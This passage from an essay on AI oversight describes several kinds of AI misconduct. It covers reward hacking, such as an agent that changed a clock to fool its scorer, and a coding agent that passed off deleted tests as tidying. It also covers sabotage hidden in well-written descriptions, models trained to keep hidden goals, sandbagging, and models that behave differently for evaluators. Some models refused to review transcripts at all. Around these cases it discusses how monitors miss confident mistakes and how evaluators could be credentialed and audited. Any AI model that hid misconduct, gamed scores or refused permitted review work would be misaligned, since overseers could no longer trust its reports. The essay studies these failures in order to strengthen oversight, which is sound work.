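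### Confident mistakes

Selective reliance is weakest when an evaluator is confident and wrong, because the reviewer doesn't see verdicts above the confidence threshold. In the tests by Li and colleagues, JEV was right on 94.7% of the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.9, so it was wrong on about 200. Depending on the test, JEV was this confident in between 12% and 21% of its mistakes on preference questions. For GPT-6, the more accurate judge overall, the share was between 25% and 41%.

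A stricter threshold helps only if the remaining mistakes have lower scores than most of the correct verdicts. JEV's confidence was less informative when the wrong answer was more elaborately written than the right one. In these pairs, a randomly chosen mistake had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct verdict 76% of the time, compared with 84% when the two answers had the same style. This matters for safety because a model can use a well-written description to hide sabotage, as the Hugging Face agent did when it made a malicious change look harmless.

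A second AI may not help either. Li and colleagues cite an experiment in which three other AI judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident mistakes.

Breast screening has a similar problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of an AI system on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, most interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Many were probably invisible at the time, but the comparison shows that an evaluator can improve on the problems people already catch without improving on the ones they miss.

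Somebody therefore has to check a random sample of the accepted judgments as well as all the escalated ones. Suppose the coding evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts a week, and the company accepts 700 of its judgments, expecting 2% to be wrong. A new version of the coding agent then starts to describe deleted tests as routine tidying, and the evaluator confidently passes those transcripts. The error rate among accepted judgments rises to 10%, but the engineer still receives about 300 escalated cases and sees nothing unusual. If she also read 50 of the 700 at random, she would probably find about five mistakes instead of the expected one.

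The sample of accepted verdicts has to be random, because choosing the least confident ones would leave out the confident mistakes that the reviewer is looking for. The reviewer should also judge each case without seeing the AI evaluator's verdict, though even that won't reveal mistakes that they would both make.

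## What a credential for an AI evaluator would certify

The company in the coding case has now picked a threshold, decided that the engineer reviews every finding of cheating, and set aside a random sample of accepted verdicts for her to judge blind. Unless somebody records these choices together, a colleague might lower the threshold or point the evaluator at a different coding agent and still quote the old error rates. A credential would permit the evaluator's use only under the conditions in which the company tested it.

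Nobody seems to issue a credential for AI evaluators yet, so the best guides to what it would contain are proposals for AI agents in general and some more familiar documents, though none of these is quite adequate.

### Scores, signatures, certificates and licences

A benchmark score measures how an evaluator did on one set of cases, but it doesn't authorize any particular use of the evaluator. The same score might justify letting the evaluator decide which transcripts an engineer reads first, but not letting it discard an agent's results.

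A digital identity credential establishes who or what is at the other end of a connection. A browser can use a website's certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site, but the site may still publish false information. Similarly, a digital signature could prove that a verdict came from a particular evaluator without making the verdict more likely to be right.

Product certificates are closer, because they usually cover a tested version of a product. A manufacturer can test a smoke alarm once and sell it to a million households. But an AI evaluator's error rates depend on each customer's instructions, threshold and cases, so two companies could buy the same certified evaluator and get very different miss rates.

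A credential for an AI evaluator could work partly like a doctor's or an accountant's licence. A licensing board tests candidates, limits them to a field and can withdraw the licence, and the issuer of an AI evaluator's credential could do the same. Withdrawal might be easier for an AI evaluator, since a company can switch off every copy at once.

A human licence also relies on what its holder stands to lose. An accountant who signs false accounts may be sued, lose her income and never work in the profession again, so she has reason to be careful even with work that nobody will check. An AI evaluator has no career or savings to lose, and nobody can sue it. Its instructions can include a duty to raise concerns, but anyone with access to the prompt can delete it.

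Licences are also broad, because a person who passes an exam on some parts of a subject can usually handle the neighbouring parts. This can't safely be assumed of AI evaluators, since Gan and colleagues found that a judge that is reliable on one kind of task may be useless on another. A credential for an AI evaluator therefore needs a much narrower scope than a licence. It also has to specify human supervision, to make up for the evaluator's lack of a personal stake.

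### What the credential has to name

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an AI agent that checked a Vietnamese bank's new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent ran in shadow mode, which usually means that it ran alongside the normal process and nobody acted on its output. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches because a rule for converting Vietnamese names dropped their accent marks. The language model may have been working correctly. A credential that named only the model would have covered both this system and one without the faulty rule.

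The credential has to identify the evaluator's exact model version, prompt, tools and threshold. It also has to name the task and the kinds of case it covers, including the system under evaluation. A new version of the coding agent could hide its cheating better, which would raise the miss rate even if the evaluator stayed the same.

The credential should state the required supervision, because error rates alone don't justify the permission it grants. A 3% false-alarm rate may be acceptable if an engineer checks every flag, but unacceptable if a flag automatically ends a project. The credential should also include the supporting evidence, the issuer's name, an expiry date and the name of the person responsible.

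Here is what a credential for the coding case could look like. All the details are invented.

| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Transcript checker, configuration 7: one dated model version and prompt 12, with the full text on file |
| Tools | Can read the transcript, instructions and original tests, and run those tests in an isolated copy; cannot edit scores |
| Threshold | Flags a transcript if it puts the chance of cheating at 0.4 or higher |
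| Task | Judge whether the coding agent raised its score in a way the instructions forbid |
| Kinds of case | Complete transcripts of coding agent version 5 repairing Python or Java programs |
| Outside the scope | Sabotage, security flaws, live monitoring, damaged transcripts, and tasks whose instructions leave unclear whether the agent may edit tests |
| Volume | At most 1,000 transcripts a week |
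| Supervision | The engineer reviews every flag before anyone discards a score, decides every case the evaluator returns as "can't tell", and judges 50 random unflagged transcripts a week blind |
| Evidence | Known-answer test, October 2026: missed 18 of 200 transcripts with cheating (9%) and flagged 24 of 800 without (3%) |
| Issuer | The company's testing office, which has no part in building or selling the coding agent |
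| Responsible person | The lead test engineer, by name; she can suspend the permission immediately and without anyone's consent |
| Valid | 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027, or until anyone changes the model, prompt, tools, threshold or coding agent |

The supervision depends on the entry for volume. Suppose the coding agent cheats in 5% of 1,000 transcripts. At the tested error rates, the evaluator would flag about 46 of the 50 cheating transcripts and about 28 of the 950 honest ones, so the engineer would have to review about 74 flagged transcripts and 50 random ones. At ten minutes each, that is more than 20 hours of work a week. If the company doubled the number of transcripts without giving her more time, she would have to start skimming, and the permission would depend on reviews she was no longer doing properly.

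The same arithmetic shows that the evaluator misses four or five cheating transcripts a week even if everything works as tested, so nobody could fairly cite the credential as proof that a particular project was free of cheating.

A company could also widen the permission in stages. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals does this, starting with a quota of cases that physicians review. In the coding case, the engineer might judge all of the first 500 transcripts, flagged or not, before moving to a weekly sample. The quota would need a pass mark, or the evaluator would be given more freedom after 500 cases however badly it had judged them.

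### When it is no longer the same evaluator

Rewriting one sentence of an evaluator's prompt may change its verdicts, even if the model, tools and threshold stay the same. The grader that Treutlein and colleagues used flagged harmless models under one wording of the question and cleared them under another. Correcting a spelling mistake will probably make no difference, but nobody can reliably tell which edits are harmless by reading them. The safest rule is that any edit suspends the evaluator's permission until it has repeated a fixed set of test cases. The retest has to be quick, or people will be tempted to make small edits without mentioning them.

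An unannounced model update is harder to deal with because the company may not know it has happened. Many companies use a model that runs on its developer's servers, and the developer could replace it while keeping the same name. The company's own code and prompt would still match the credential. The company can ask the developer for a fixed version and written notice of any change, and it can run a few cases with known answers every day in case the notice never arrives.

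If the company runs a thousand copies of an evaluator at the same time, one credential can cover them all as long as they have the same configuration and work separately, since the test results apply equally to each. But the copies will tend to make the same mistake, whereas a thousand licensed accountants would make many different ones. A fault in one copy is probably present in all of them, so the limit on volume has to apply to all the copies together.

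Copies that exchange messages or keep memories need a separate test. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used a shared message board, and testing one agent alone would have revealed little about what they did together.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an AI agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one technical specification, such as a model with its prompts and tools, in one environment. It would sit in the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it. A scoring program could then reject verdicts from any evaluator without a valid certificate.

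To get a certificate, the developer gives an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which argue that a system is safe in a given setting. The outside body then runs its own private tests. It issues the certificate if the results support the developer's case, and otherwise asks for a revised agent or case. A change to the agent's specification or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer then has to apply again, although the body could handle minor updates faster.

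The biggest problem with applying the certificate to AI evaluators is that it covers how much a user takes part, not whether the agent's judgments are right. An evaluator could hold a level 4 certificate, ask for approval whenever it should, and still give the engineer a wrong verdict every time.

"No higher" is also difficult to prove. An evaluator that asked for approval in 500 test situations might still act alone in the next one. A technical barrier that stops the evaluator from changing a score without the engineer's consent would be much better evidence than good conduct in tests.

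A low autonomy level can also be falsely reassuring. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money entirely by itself with one that needs a user's approval to do so. The risks are similar if the user only has to click "approve", even though most people would call the second agent safer. The autonomy level is still a reasonable way to fill in the supervision entry of a credential, as long as error rates for the task appear beside it. Feng and colleagues propose the certificate but haven't tried it out.

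### The operational envelope

Tuan and Sanyal want the certificate to cover more. Their "operational envelope" specifies the actions an agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety rules it must never break, the regulations that apply to it, and its level of autonomy. In their example, an agent that looks for money laundering may flag a transaction, file a report or escalate, but may not approve a loan. It must never tell a customer that it has filed a report about them.

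Software then generates test situations from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts and rules. Each regulation has at least one case in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should notice a violation. An AI judge marks the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of the tests is approved, and one that passes less than 80% is rejected. A person must review any agent in between before it goes into use.

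The resulting Trust Certificate contains the envelope, the tests, the results, the verdict and the date. A cryptographic signature ties it to one version of the code, the model and the ontology, and a change to any of them makes it invalid. It also expires and can't be transferred to another agent. These restrictions address the identity problem more strictly than a faster procedure for minor updates, though they still depend on the company knowing which model it is using.

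The evidence for the proposal is much weaker than the design. Tuan and Sanyal require the tests to cover 95% of the applicable regulations. In their main experiment, their method's tests covered 48.3% of 125 requirements. This was significantly more than the 33.1% covered by a method based on invented user personas, but not significantly more than the coverage from a model given only the agent's role and industry. When they planted 25 faults in agents, their tests caught 40% in actual runs, the lowest of the four methods, although the differences weren't significant.

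No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, and Tuan and Sanyal call both pass marks illustrative because nobody has compared them with the rate of incidents in real use. They acknowledge that the same Claude model wrote the tests and judged the results in the main experiment. When they repeated the experiment with two other models writing the tests, they kept the same judge. They disclose that Tuan founded the company whose platform they evaluated.

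A single pass mark would be a poor fit for evaluators, because an evaluator that clears every transcript can still score 95% if only 5% of them contain cheating. A credential has to give the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately. A certificate that relies on an AI judge is also somewhat circular, because the judge is itself an AI evaluator that someone would need to have tested first.

### Who could issue it

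An evaluator's developer knows the most about it. The developer can guarantee a fixed model version and can see when something has changed, but it also wants to sell the product and rarely has the customer's own cases to test on.

The company that uses the evaluator does have those cases, along with people who know what counts as cheating in them. But if a product launch depends on the evaluator, the company's testing office may give in to pressure and accept a miss rate it would have refused a month earlier. A small company may not have a separate testing office.

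An independent body could keep its test cases secret and compare evaluators from different developers. Feng and colleagues suggest that the issuer could be a non-profit such as METR, a private company or a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The secret tests should look like ordinary work, because an AI evaluator that recognised its examiner could do better in the test than in use. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found in August 2026 that advanced models adapt their behaviour to whoever they seem to be talking to. The models tended to give more cautious answers to employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average.

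A state can make a credential compulsory and punish people who misuse it, but it is slow. California's two new laws, for example, give the responsible agency until 2028 and 2029 to set up its procedures. By then, companies will probably have replaced today's AI evaluators several times.

Dividing the job is probably the most workable arrangement. An independent body could test a model and prompt on secret cases, and the company using them could add results from its own transcripts before issuing the permission. The outside test would make it harder for the company to fool itself, and the company's own results would show whether the published error rates hold for its work.

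### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both concern audits of the controls a company puts in place for an AI system to comply with state law. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduce the final texts.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What it creates | A state designation, "independent verification organization" | A public registry of AI auditors |
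| Compulsory? | No, and developers don't have to hire a designated organisation | Yes, from 1 January 2029, for anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit |
| Who counts as an AI auditor | A person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation | A person, partnership or corporation |
| Evidence of competence | Qualifications, technical staff, and the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods the applicant proposes to use | A standard operating procedure, and staff who together have the necessary skills |
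| Independence | Payment at market rates, but never conditional on the result | No audits of the auditor's own work, and no interests likely to impair independence |
| Reporting changes | Once a year | Within 90 days of a change that materially affects published information |
| Losing the status | The agency must write procedures for suspension and termination | Removal, after notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision |

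Both laws therefore license people and organisations. An AI evaluator can't register or apply for designation, and neither law mentions AI tools that do part of an audit. Some general clauses would still cover such tools. An applicant under SB 813 would presumably have to list an AI evaluator among its "technologies". Under AB 1405, the operating procedure must describe the basis for any claim the auditor makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its protocols. An auditor that advertised a 5% miss rate would have to explain where the number came from, but the clause wouldn't apply to an auditor that made no such claim.

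AB 1405 also requires auditors to use independent professional judgment, to report material gaps in their evidence and to keep the supporting documents for ten years. An auditor who forwarded an AI evaluator's findings unread would probably breach the first duty. But the law sets no maximum error rate for tools, and it doesn't require auditors to test a tool before using it or to tell the client which findings came from one. The agency could add such rules, because the law lets it adopt further professional standards.

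The law relies partly on employees to notice bad work, and it prohibits auditors from retaliating against staff who report violations. If an auditor replaces ten junior analysts with an AI evaluator, ten fewer people are in a position to notice and report a problem, and nothing in the law makes up for that.

Much AI evaluation falls outside both laws. The company in the coding case is checking its own agent's test scores for its own purposes, so it isn't conducting a covered audit for a third party and needs no registration.

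According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce representative opposed AB 1405 as premature because AI auditing had no objective standards for judging auditors, and warned that a registry without such standards would create distrust. The final law only partly addresses this objection. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. SB 813 requires the agency to develop designation criteria by January 2028, but they apply only to organisations that want the designation. Under both laws, listing an auditor or publishing criteria is not a state endorsement.

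More rules may follow. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that Newsom has assembled an expert group. The group is due to recommend in November 2026 whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit and whether it should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept evaluators inside their companies.

### Auditors who want to be invited back

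Independent evaluators usually work under contract to the companies they assess. California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit they are careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted.

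SB 813 addresses the most obvious form of this problem by banning payment that depends on the result. It doesn't address the form Bauer-Kahan describes, in which the auditor collects the full fee for a critical report but never gets another contract. AB 1405 prohibits interests that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, but reasonable payment for an audit isn't by itself such an interest.

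Siegel-Singh proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter asking companies to give several groups access and let those groups keep editorial control. Either measure would make it harder for a company to punish one critical auditor. Compulsory audits would also help, although Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that companies often do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement.

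Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, with the right to publish what they find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who work and socialise with the staff will find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Under the proposal, Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not suppress a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects the redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

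An AI evaluator can lose its independence without befriending the staff of the company it audits. METR's AI analysts often adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating. They also ran on an OpenAI model, with free computing credits from OpenAI, while investigating OpenAI's agents. AB 1405 prohibits auditors from assessing their own work but doesn't explicitly prohibit them from using the audited company's model to do the assessment. A credential should therefore name the developer of the evaluator's model and whoever pays to run it.

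### Who answers for a wrong finding

An AI evaluator can't pay damages or explain itself to a court, so someone else must answer for its mistakes. Outsiders will usually look first to the organisation that acted on the finding. Tuan and Sanyal point out that Vietnam's anti-money-laundering law would hold the bank, not the vendor, liable for the two sanctions matches that the bank's agent missed. British audit firms are in a similar position, since the Financial Reporting Council's guidance leaves people accountable for an audit whatever tools they use.

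A credential doesn't remove that responsibility. An earlier version of California's SB 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. In the final law, an audit that follows the published standards is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The final rule is better for AI evaluators because a credential shows that a company tested its evaluator, but the company may still have used the evaluator outside its scope or skipped the reviews.

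AB 1405 requires the auditor to sign and date a statement that it followed the law's requirements. An auditor that breaks them can lose its registration and be referred to the state's Attorney General. But a mistaken finding isn't automatically a violation, so an auditor that follows every rule could report one and stay on the registry.

Within a company, people and offices should be responsible for what they control. In the specimen, the engineer is responsible for a false accusation if she approved the flag without opening the transcript. She isn't responsible for every cheating transcript the evaluator clears, because whoever accepted its 9% miss rate accepted in advance that it would clear some. The testing office is responsible if it labelled its test cases wrongly. If the model's developer promised a fixed version but changed it, the company may have a claim against the developer but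 still has to correct the scores.

Naming one responsible person can also give a company someone convenient to blame. If managers send the engineer 3,000 transcripts a week when only 1,000 are permitted, she isn't responsible for the resulting mistakes just because her name is on the credential. She should be able to refuse the extra work in writing, and the company should keep her refusal with the evaluator's records.

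## Tests of an AI evaluator against known answers

The error rates in the specimen credential mean something only if the company knew which of its test transcripts contained cheating. It could have asked experts to label real transcripts, planted cheating in some transcripts, or waited for later events to reveal it. But experts can be wrong, planted problems may not resemble real ones, and later events expose only some of an evaluator's mistakes.

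### Comparing the evaluator with experts

When experts disagree about a transcript, it isn't obvious whose label should count as the known answer. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) avoids this choice by testing whether an AI's labels match those of a group of people about as well as one member's labels do. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 labelled cases.

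Suppose three experts judge the same 100 transcripts for cheating. The company sets one expert aside and compares both her verdicts and the AI's with those of the other two. The AI does at least as well as she does on 85 transcripts, and she does at least as well as the AI on 90. Ties count for both, so the figures add up to more than 100. The company then repeats the comparison, setting aside each of the other experts in turn.

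The AI can win a comparison without being better than the expert, because its labels are cheaper. It only has to show that

AI's share > expert's share − ε

where ε is the allowance for cost. In the example the AI trails by 5 points. With 100 transcripts, a statistical test can rule out a gap as large as 20 points, so the AI wins if ε is 0.2. It passes overall if it wins at least half the comparisons, after a correction for running several tests at once.

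Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. A company looking for sabotage would probably use experts, so these settings would apply the more lenient standard to some of its most serious judgments. The company would do better to base ε on how much harm extra mistakes could cause.

The basic version of the test can also pass an AI that misses every instance of a rare problem. If the experts agree that 5 of the 100 transcripts contain cheating, an AI that clears all 100 ties with each expert on 95 and loses on 5, which is enough to pass with ε at 0.2. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for unbalanced labels, which a company looking for rare misconduct would need.

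*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that handles this example better. For each case, the new test draws three human labels and replaces one with the AI's, then measures how much agreement changes across the whole set. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of raters. By default, the AI passes if the test can rule out a rise of more than 10% in disagreement. The AI that clears everything would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48 and fail. The test also works when different people have labelled different cases, as often happens with large datasets.

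Under the default instructions, AI judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 35%. The figure rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each judge's best result from up to five ways of prompting it, though some of that increase could be luck. Results varied widely by task, with every judge passing the test on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing the one on a dataset about persuasion.

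One of the datasets, a collection of photographs, had labels that didn't depend on the annotators. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. This is good evidence that the test works when people are usually right, as they were on 94% of these photographs. It is weaker evidence that the test works for judging whether an agent meant to deceive someone, where people may be wrong far more often.

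Neither test can expose a mistake that the human judges share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for judgments such as "cheated" or "did not cheat", the ideal AI under their test always gives the majority's answer. If most of the experts mistook sabotage for an honest error, an AI that recognised it would score lower. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, an AI that answered at random began to pass once agreement between people fell below 0.1, so they recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

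### Fixed pass marks

A company could instead settle on one set of correct labels and require a minimum score. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for AI judges that assess how chatbots report the news. They wanted two experts to reach an alpha of at least 0.67 with each other, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The AI judge then had to score above 0.70 on F1 against the settled labels. For a single kind of problem,

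F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

Very different evaluators can have the same F1 score of 0.70. If there are 100 real problems, an evaluator that finds 54 of them and raises no false alarms gets this score, and so does one that finds all 100 and raises 85 false alarms. The second would be far more useful for choosing transcripts for a person to read, but far more dangerous if each flag automatically ended a project.

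The way people average F1 can hide even more. For their main results, Goldfarb and colleagues average the F1 scores for all categories, giving larger categories more weight. This is reasonable for sorting news sources into six types but would be a poor way to approve a sabotage detector. If 1% of transcripts contained sabotage, an evaluator that cleared every transcript would have a weighted F1 of about 0.985.

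Goldfarb and colleagues' AI judges all passed, with scores between 0.79 and 0.97. The lowest score was for identifying a political lean, where the two experts' own agreement, an alpha of 0.65, had fallen just short of passing. Goldfarb and colleagues treat that result as promising and are still revising the instructions. They acknowledge that expert consensus isn't objective truth and that another panel might have produced different labels.

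Automated essay scoring has used pass marks for longer. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed guidelines for high-stakes tests, and Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, describe the thresholds that testing programmes commonly take from them:

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the AI and a human marker (weighted kappa) | At least 0.70 |
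| Loss of agreement compared with two human markers | Less than 0.10 |
| Difference between the AI's average mark and the human average, in standard deviations | Less than 0.15 |

The weighted kappa gives a two-point disagreement four times the weight of a one-point disagreement. The 0.70 threshold is based on the idea that a correlation of that size accounts for about half the variation in scores, since 0.7² is 0.49. An AI fails the second threshold if it agrees with people much less than they agree with each other, and the third if it is generally too harsh or too lenient.

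An AI can pass and still predict a student's true score badly, meaning the average she would get from a great many markers. Casabianca and colleagues, who work for the testing organisation ETS, describe a question on which the AI's kappa was 0.86 and its average mark was almost the same as the human average. They also calculated

PRMSE = 1 − (AI's mean squared error / mean squared error from giving everyone the average score)

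where the errors are distances from the true scores. The result was 0.25, so the AI's marks removed only a quarter of the error that would come from giving every student the same mark. Nobody has established a pass mark for this measure.

Besides agreement, Williamson and his colleagues wanted evidence that the scoring suited the purpose of the exam, that scores were related to independent measures of ability, and that the system worked across different tasks. They also wanted to know how it affected different groups of students. A credential for an AI evaluator could borrow most of this list. Comparing groups, for example, might show that an evaluator agrees with experts overall but raises false alarms mainly about agents that write in poor English.

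### A separate test for each quality

In *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)*, Knights, Conlan and colleagues (2026) tested an AI judge at Westminster City Council in London. The council was preparing a chatbot to answer questions about its website. Two people and the judge, a small OpenAI model, rated 118 test conversations on seven qualities, including relevance, toxicity and whether the chatbot had refused a request.

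The researchers found no clear difference between the AI's and the humans' ratings on six qualities, but the AI was much harsher on conciseness. Its odds of giving a higher conciseness rating were about a sixth of the humans'. An overall agreement score could easily have hidden this. The council could reasonably use the AI to measure relevance across all 865 conversations, but the AI's conciseness ratings might have led staff to shorten answers that people already found short enough.

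Even the good results need careful reading because the researchers compared the general level of the AI and human ratings. An AI that flagged as many unsafe conversations as the humans did, but different ones, could look equivalent.

Calderon and colleagues found similar differences within a single medical task. All the models they tested on images of skin lesions passed on colour, but they struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical or had an irregular border. Permission to "assess skin lesions" would have covered both. Similarly, an evaluator that recognises edited tests may be poor at recognising deliberate underperformance, so a credential for "detecting misconduct" would be too broad.

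### Problems planted in models

Planting a problem avoids some disputes between experts, because whoever planted it knows it is there. Anthropic tested its auditing agents this way in 2025. One of them, the investigator, had to discover a goal that researchers had trained a model to keep secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that had tried the same challenge succeeded.

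A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fix on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. A credential based on the combined system wouldn't cover a company that ran one agent by itself to save money, because the single agent is a different evaluator.

Anthropic's other agents had easier or broader tasks. One wrote tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Another agent looked for anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic had used the hidden-goal challenge while developing the investigator, which may have made the investigator's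 score unrepresentative. All these results are more than a year old, so they are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

AuditBench is much more varied. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each copy of a Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They instilled each behaviour by training the model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

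The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI decided that any of the guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Extra tools often didn't help the agent, even when they revealed useful evidence. One tool let the agent give the model raw text to continue outside the chat format, which can expose things the model hides in conversation. Agents with this tool did no better than agents without it, and they never used it in two thirds of runs. The success rate rose to 58% when Sheshadri and colleagues had another model generate a varied set of prompts and return all the results.

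Some agents had the evidence but misunderstood it. Summaries from Petri described one model becoming increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but agents took it for flattery. Other tools produced false leads. Altering models' internal activity to try to make them more honest led some to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Good results for a tool tested by itself therefore don't justify permission for an agent that uses it, so the company has to test the agent and its tools together.

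The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. Tools that helped with the easy models often made results worse on the hard ones. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that develops a hidden goal by itself. Such a model could be unlike any of these models, since their narrow training may leave traces that make a behaviour easier to find.

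AuditBench also can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. An agent could make nine false accusations and one correct one and still get full credit. Anthropic's blind audit included two benign models, but a credentialing test would need many more. Planted problems can also be too hard to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the auditors couldn't reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities and which were benign.

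### Answers that arrive later

Later events can sometimes show whether an evaluator was right without anyone staging a problem. Breast screening researchers, for example, count the cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear result. Knights and colleagues suggest using people's actions similarly, for instance by recording whether a user confirms the category an AI chose for a request. That evidence is easy to collect, but a user may confirm a wrong category because the AI suggested it.

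When the correct answers emerge only later, people usually learn more of them for the cases an evaluator flagged than for the cases it didn't, which can make its miss rate look too low. Suppose an evaluator flags 80 of 100 real problems and people investigate every flag, but they only ever discover 2 of the 20 problems it missed. The company would then know of 82 problems and calculate a miss rate of 2.4% (2 of 82), although the true rate is 20%.

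Sandbagging is especially hard to confirm from answers that become known later. If a model fails a task and later completes it, it may have been hiding its ability or may have failed the first time by chance. Later answers are therefore most useful for adding real mistakes to the next test. A company that relied on them alone would have to use the evaluator for months before learning whether it should have been used at all.

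### METR's labelled transcripts

METR (2025) combined real and staged misconduct in MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents working on software and research tasks. METR had been using AI monitors in its own evaluations but had no reliable way to measure their mistakes.

METR found examples of reward hacking by looking for implausible scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack". In reward hacking, an agent exploits a flaw in a task to get a better score. People reviewed every example, including 103 that nobody had prompted. Searching this way probably favours obvious cases, since an agent that cheats for a modest gain and never mentions it would be harder to find. METR warns that the proportions in the dataset don't show how common the behaviour is.

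METR looked for real examples of strategic sandbagging and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning. METR had another model rewrite those passages, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". The correct labels for these cases are known, but the cases may be easier to detect than real sandbagging because the model often states its plan.

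The "harmless" labels can be wrong too. Reviewers confirmed 1,014 transcripts as harmless, and METR presumed that another 8,229 were, with an estimated label error of 6%. At that rate, about 490 of the 8,229 labels would be wrong, which is more than the roughly 410 false alarms that an evaluator with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise. A test on these transcripts could therefore penalise an evaluator for flagging misconduct that METR had overlooked. METR reported its monitors' results only on the reviewed cases.

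METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor had little effect on detecting reward hacking, which usually leaves evidence in the code, but made sandbagging harder to detect. A credential should therefore state whether the evaluator can read the agent's reasoning.

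Some of the missed cases were blatant. One agent had to make a program run faster, but instead changed the clock so that the scorer would measure only a thousandth of the elapsed time. The monitor gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. During a real evaluation, METR's monitors also missed a few obvious cases that METR found by other methods.

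In October 2026 Hall and Thompson repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, clearly more than a year earlier. They caught about 80% of the sandbagging, almost the same as before. One possible reason is that some sandbagging leaves no evidence in a single transcript, so even a better auditor would miss it. METR had published much of the dataset in 2025, so the newer models could have seen some of it in training.

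Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to review any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have avoided the refusals, but they used METR's prompt to keep the results comparable. Refusals matter for a credential because a more capable model isn't necessarily a more usable auditor. They can also be dangerous if the software treats a missing answer as "not flagged", because an evaluator that refuses every case will then appear to have found nothing wrong. The test should count refusals separately, and the company should send those cases to a person.

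### One hundred thousand transcripts

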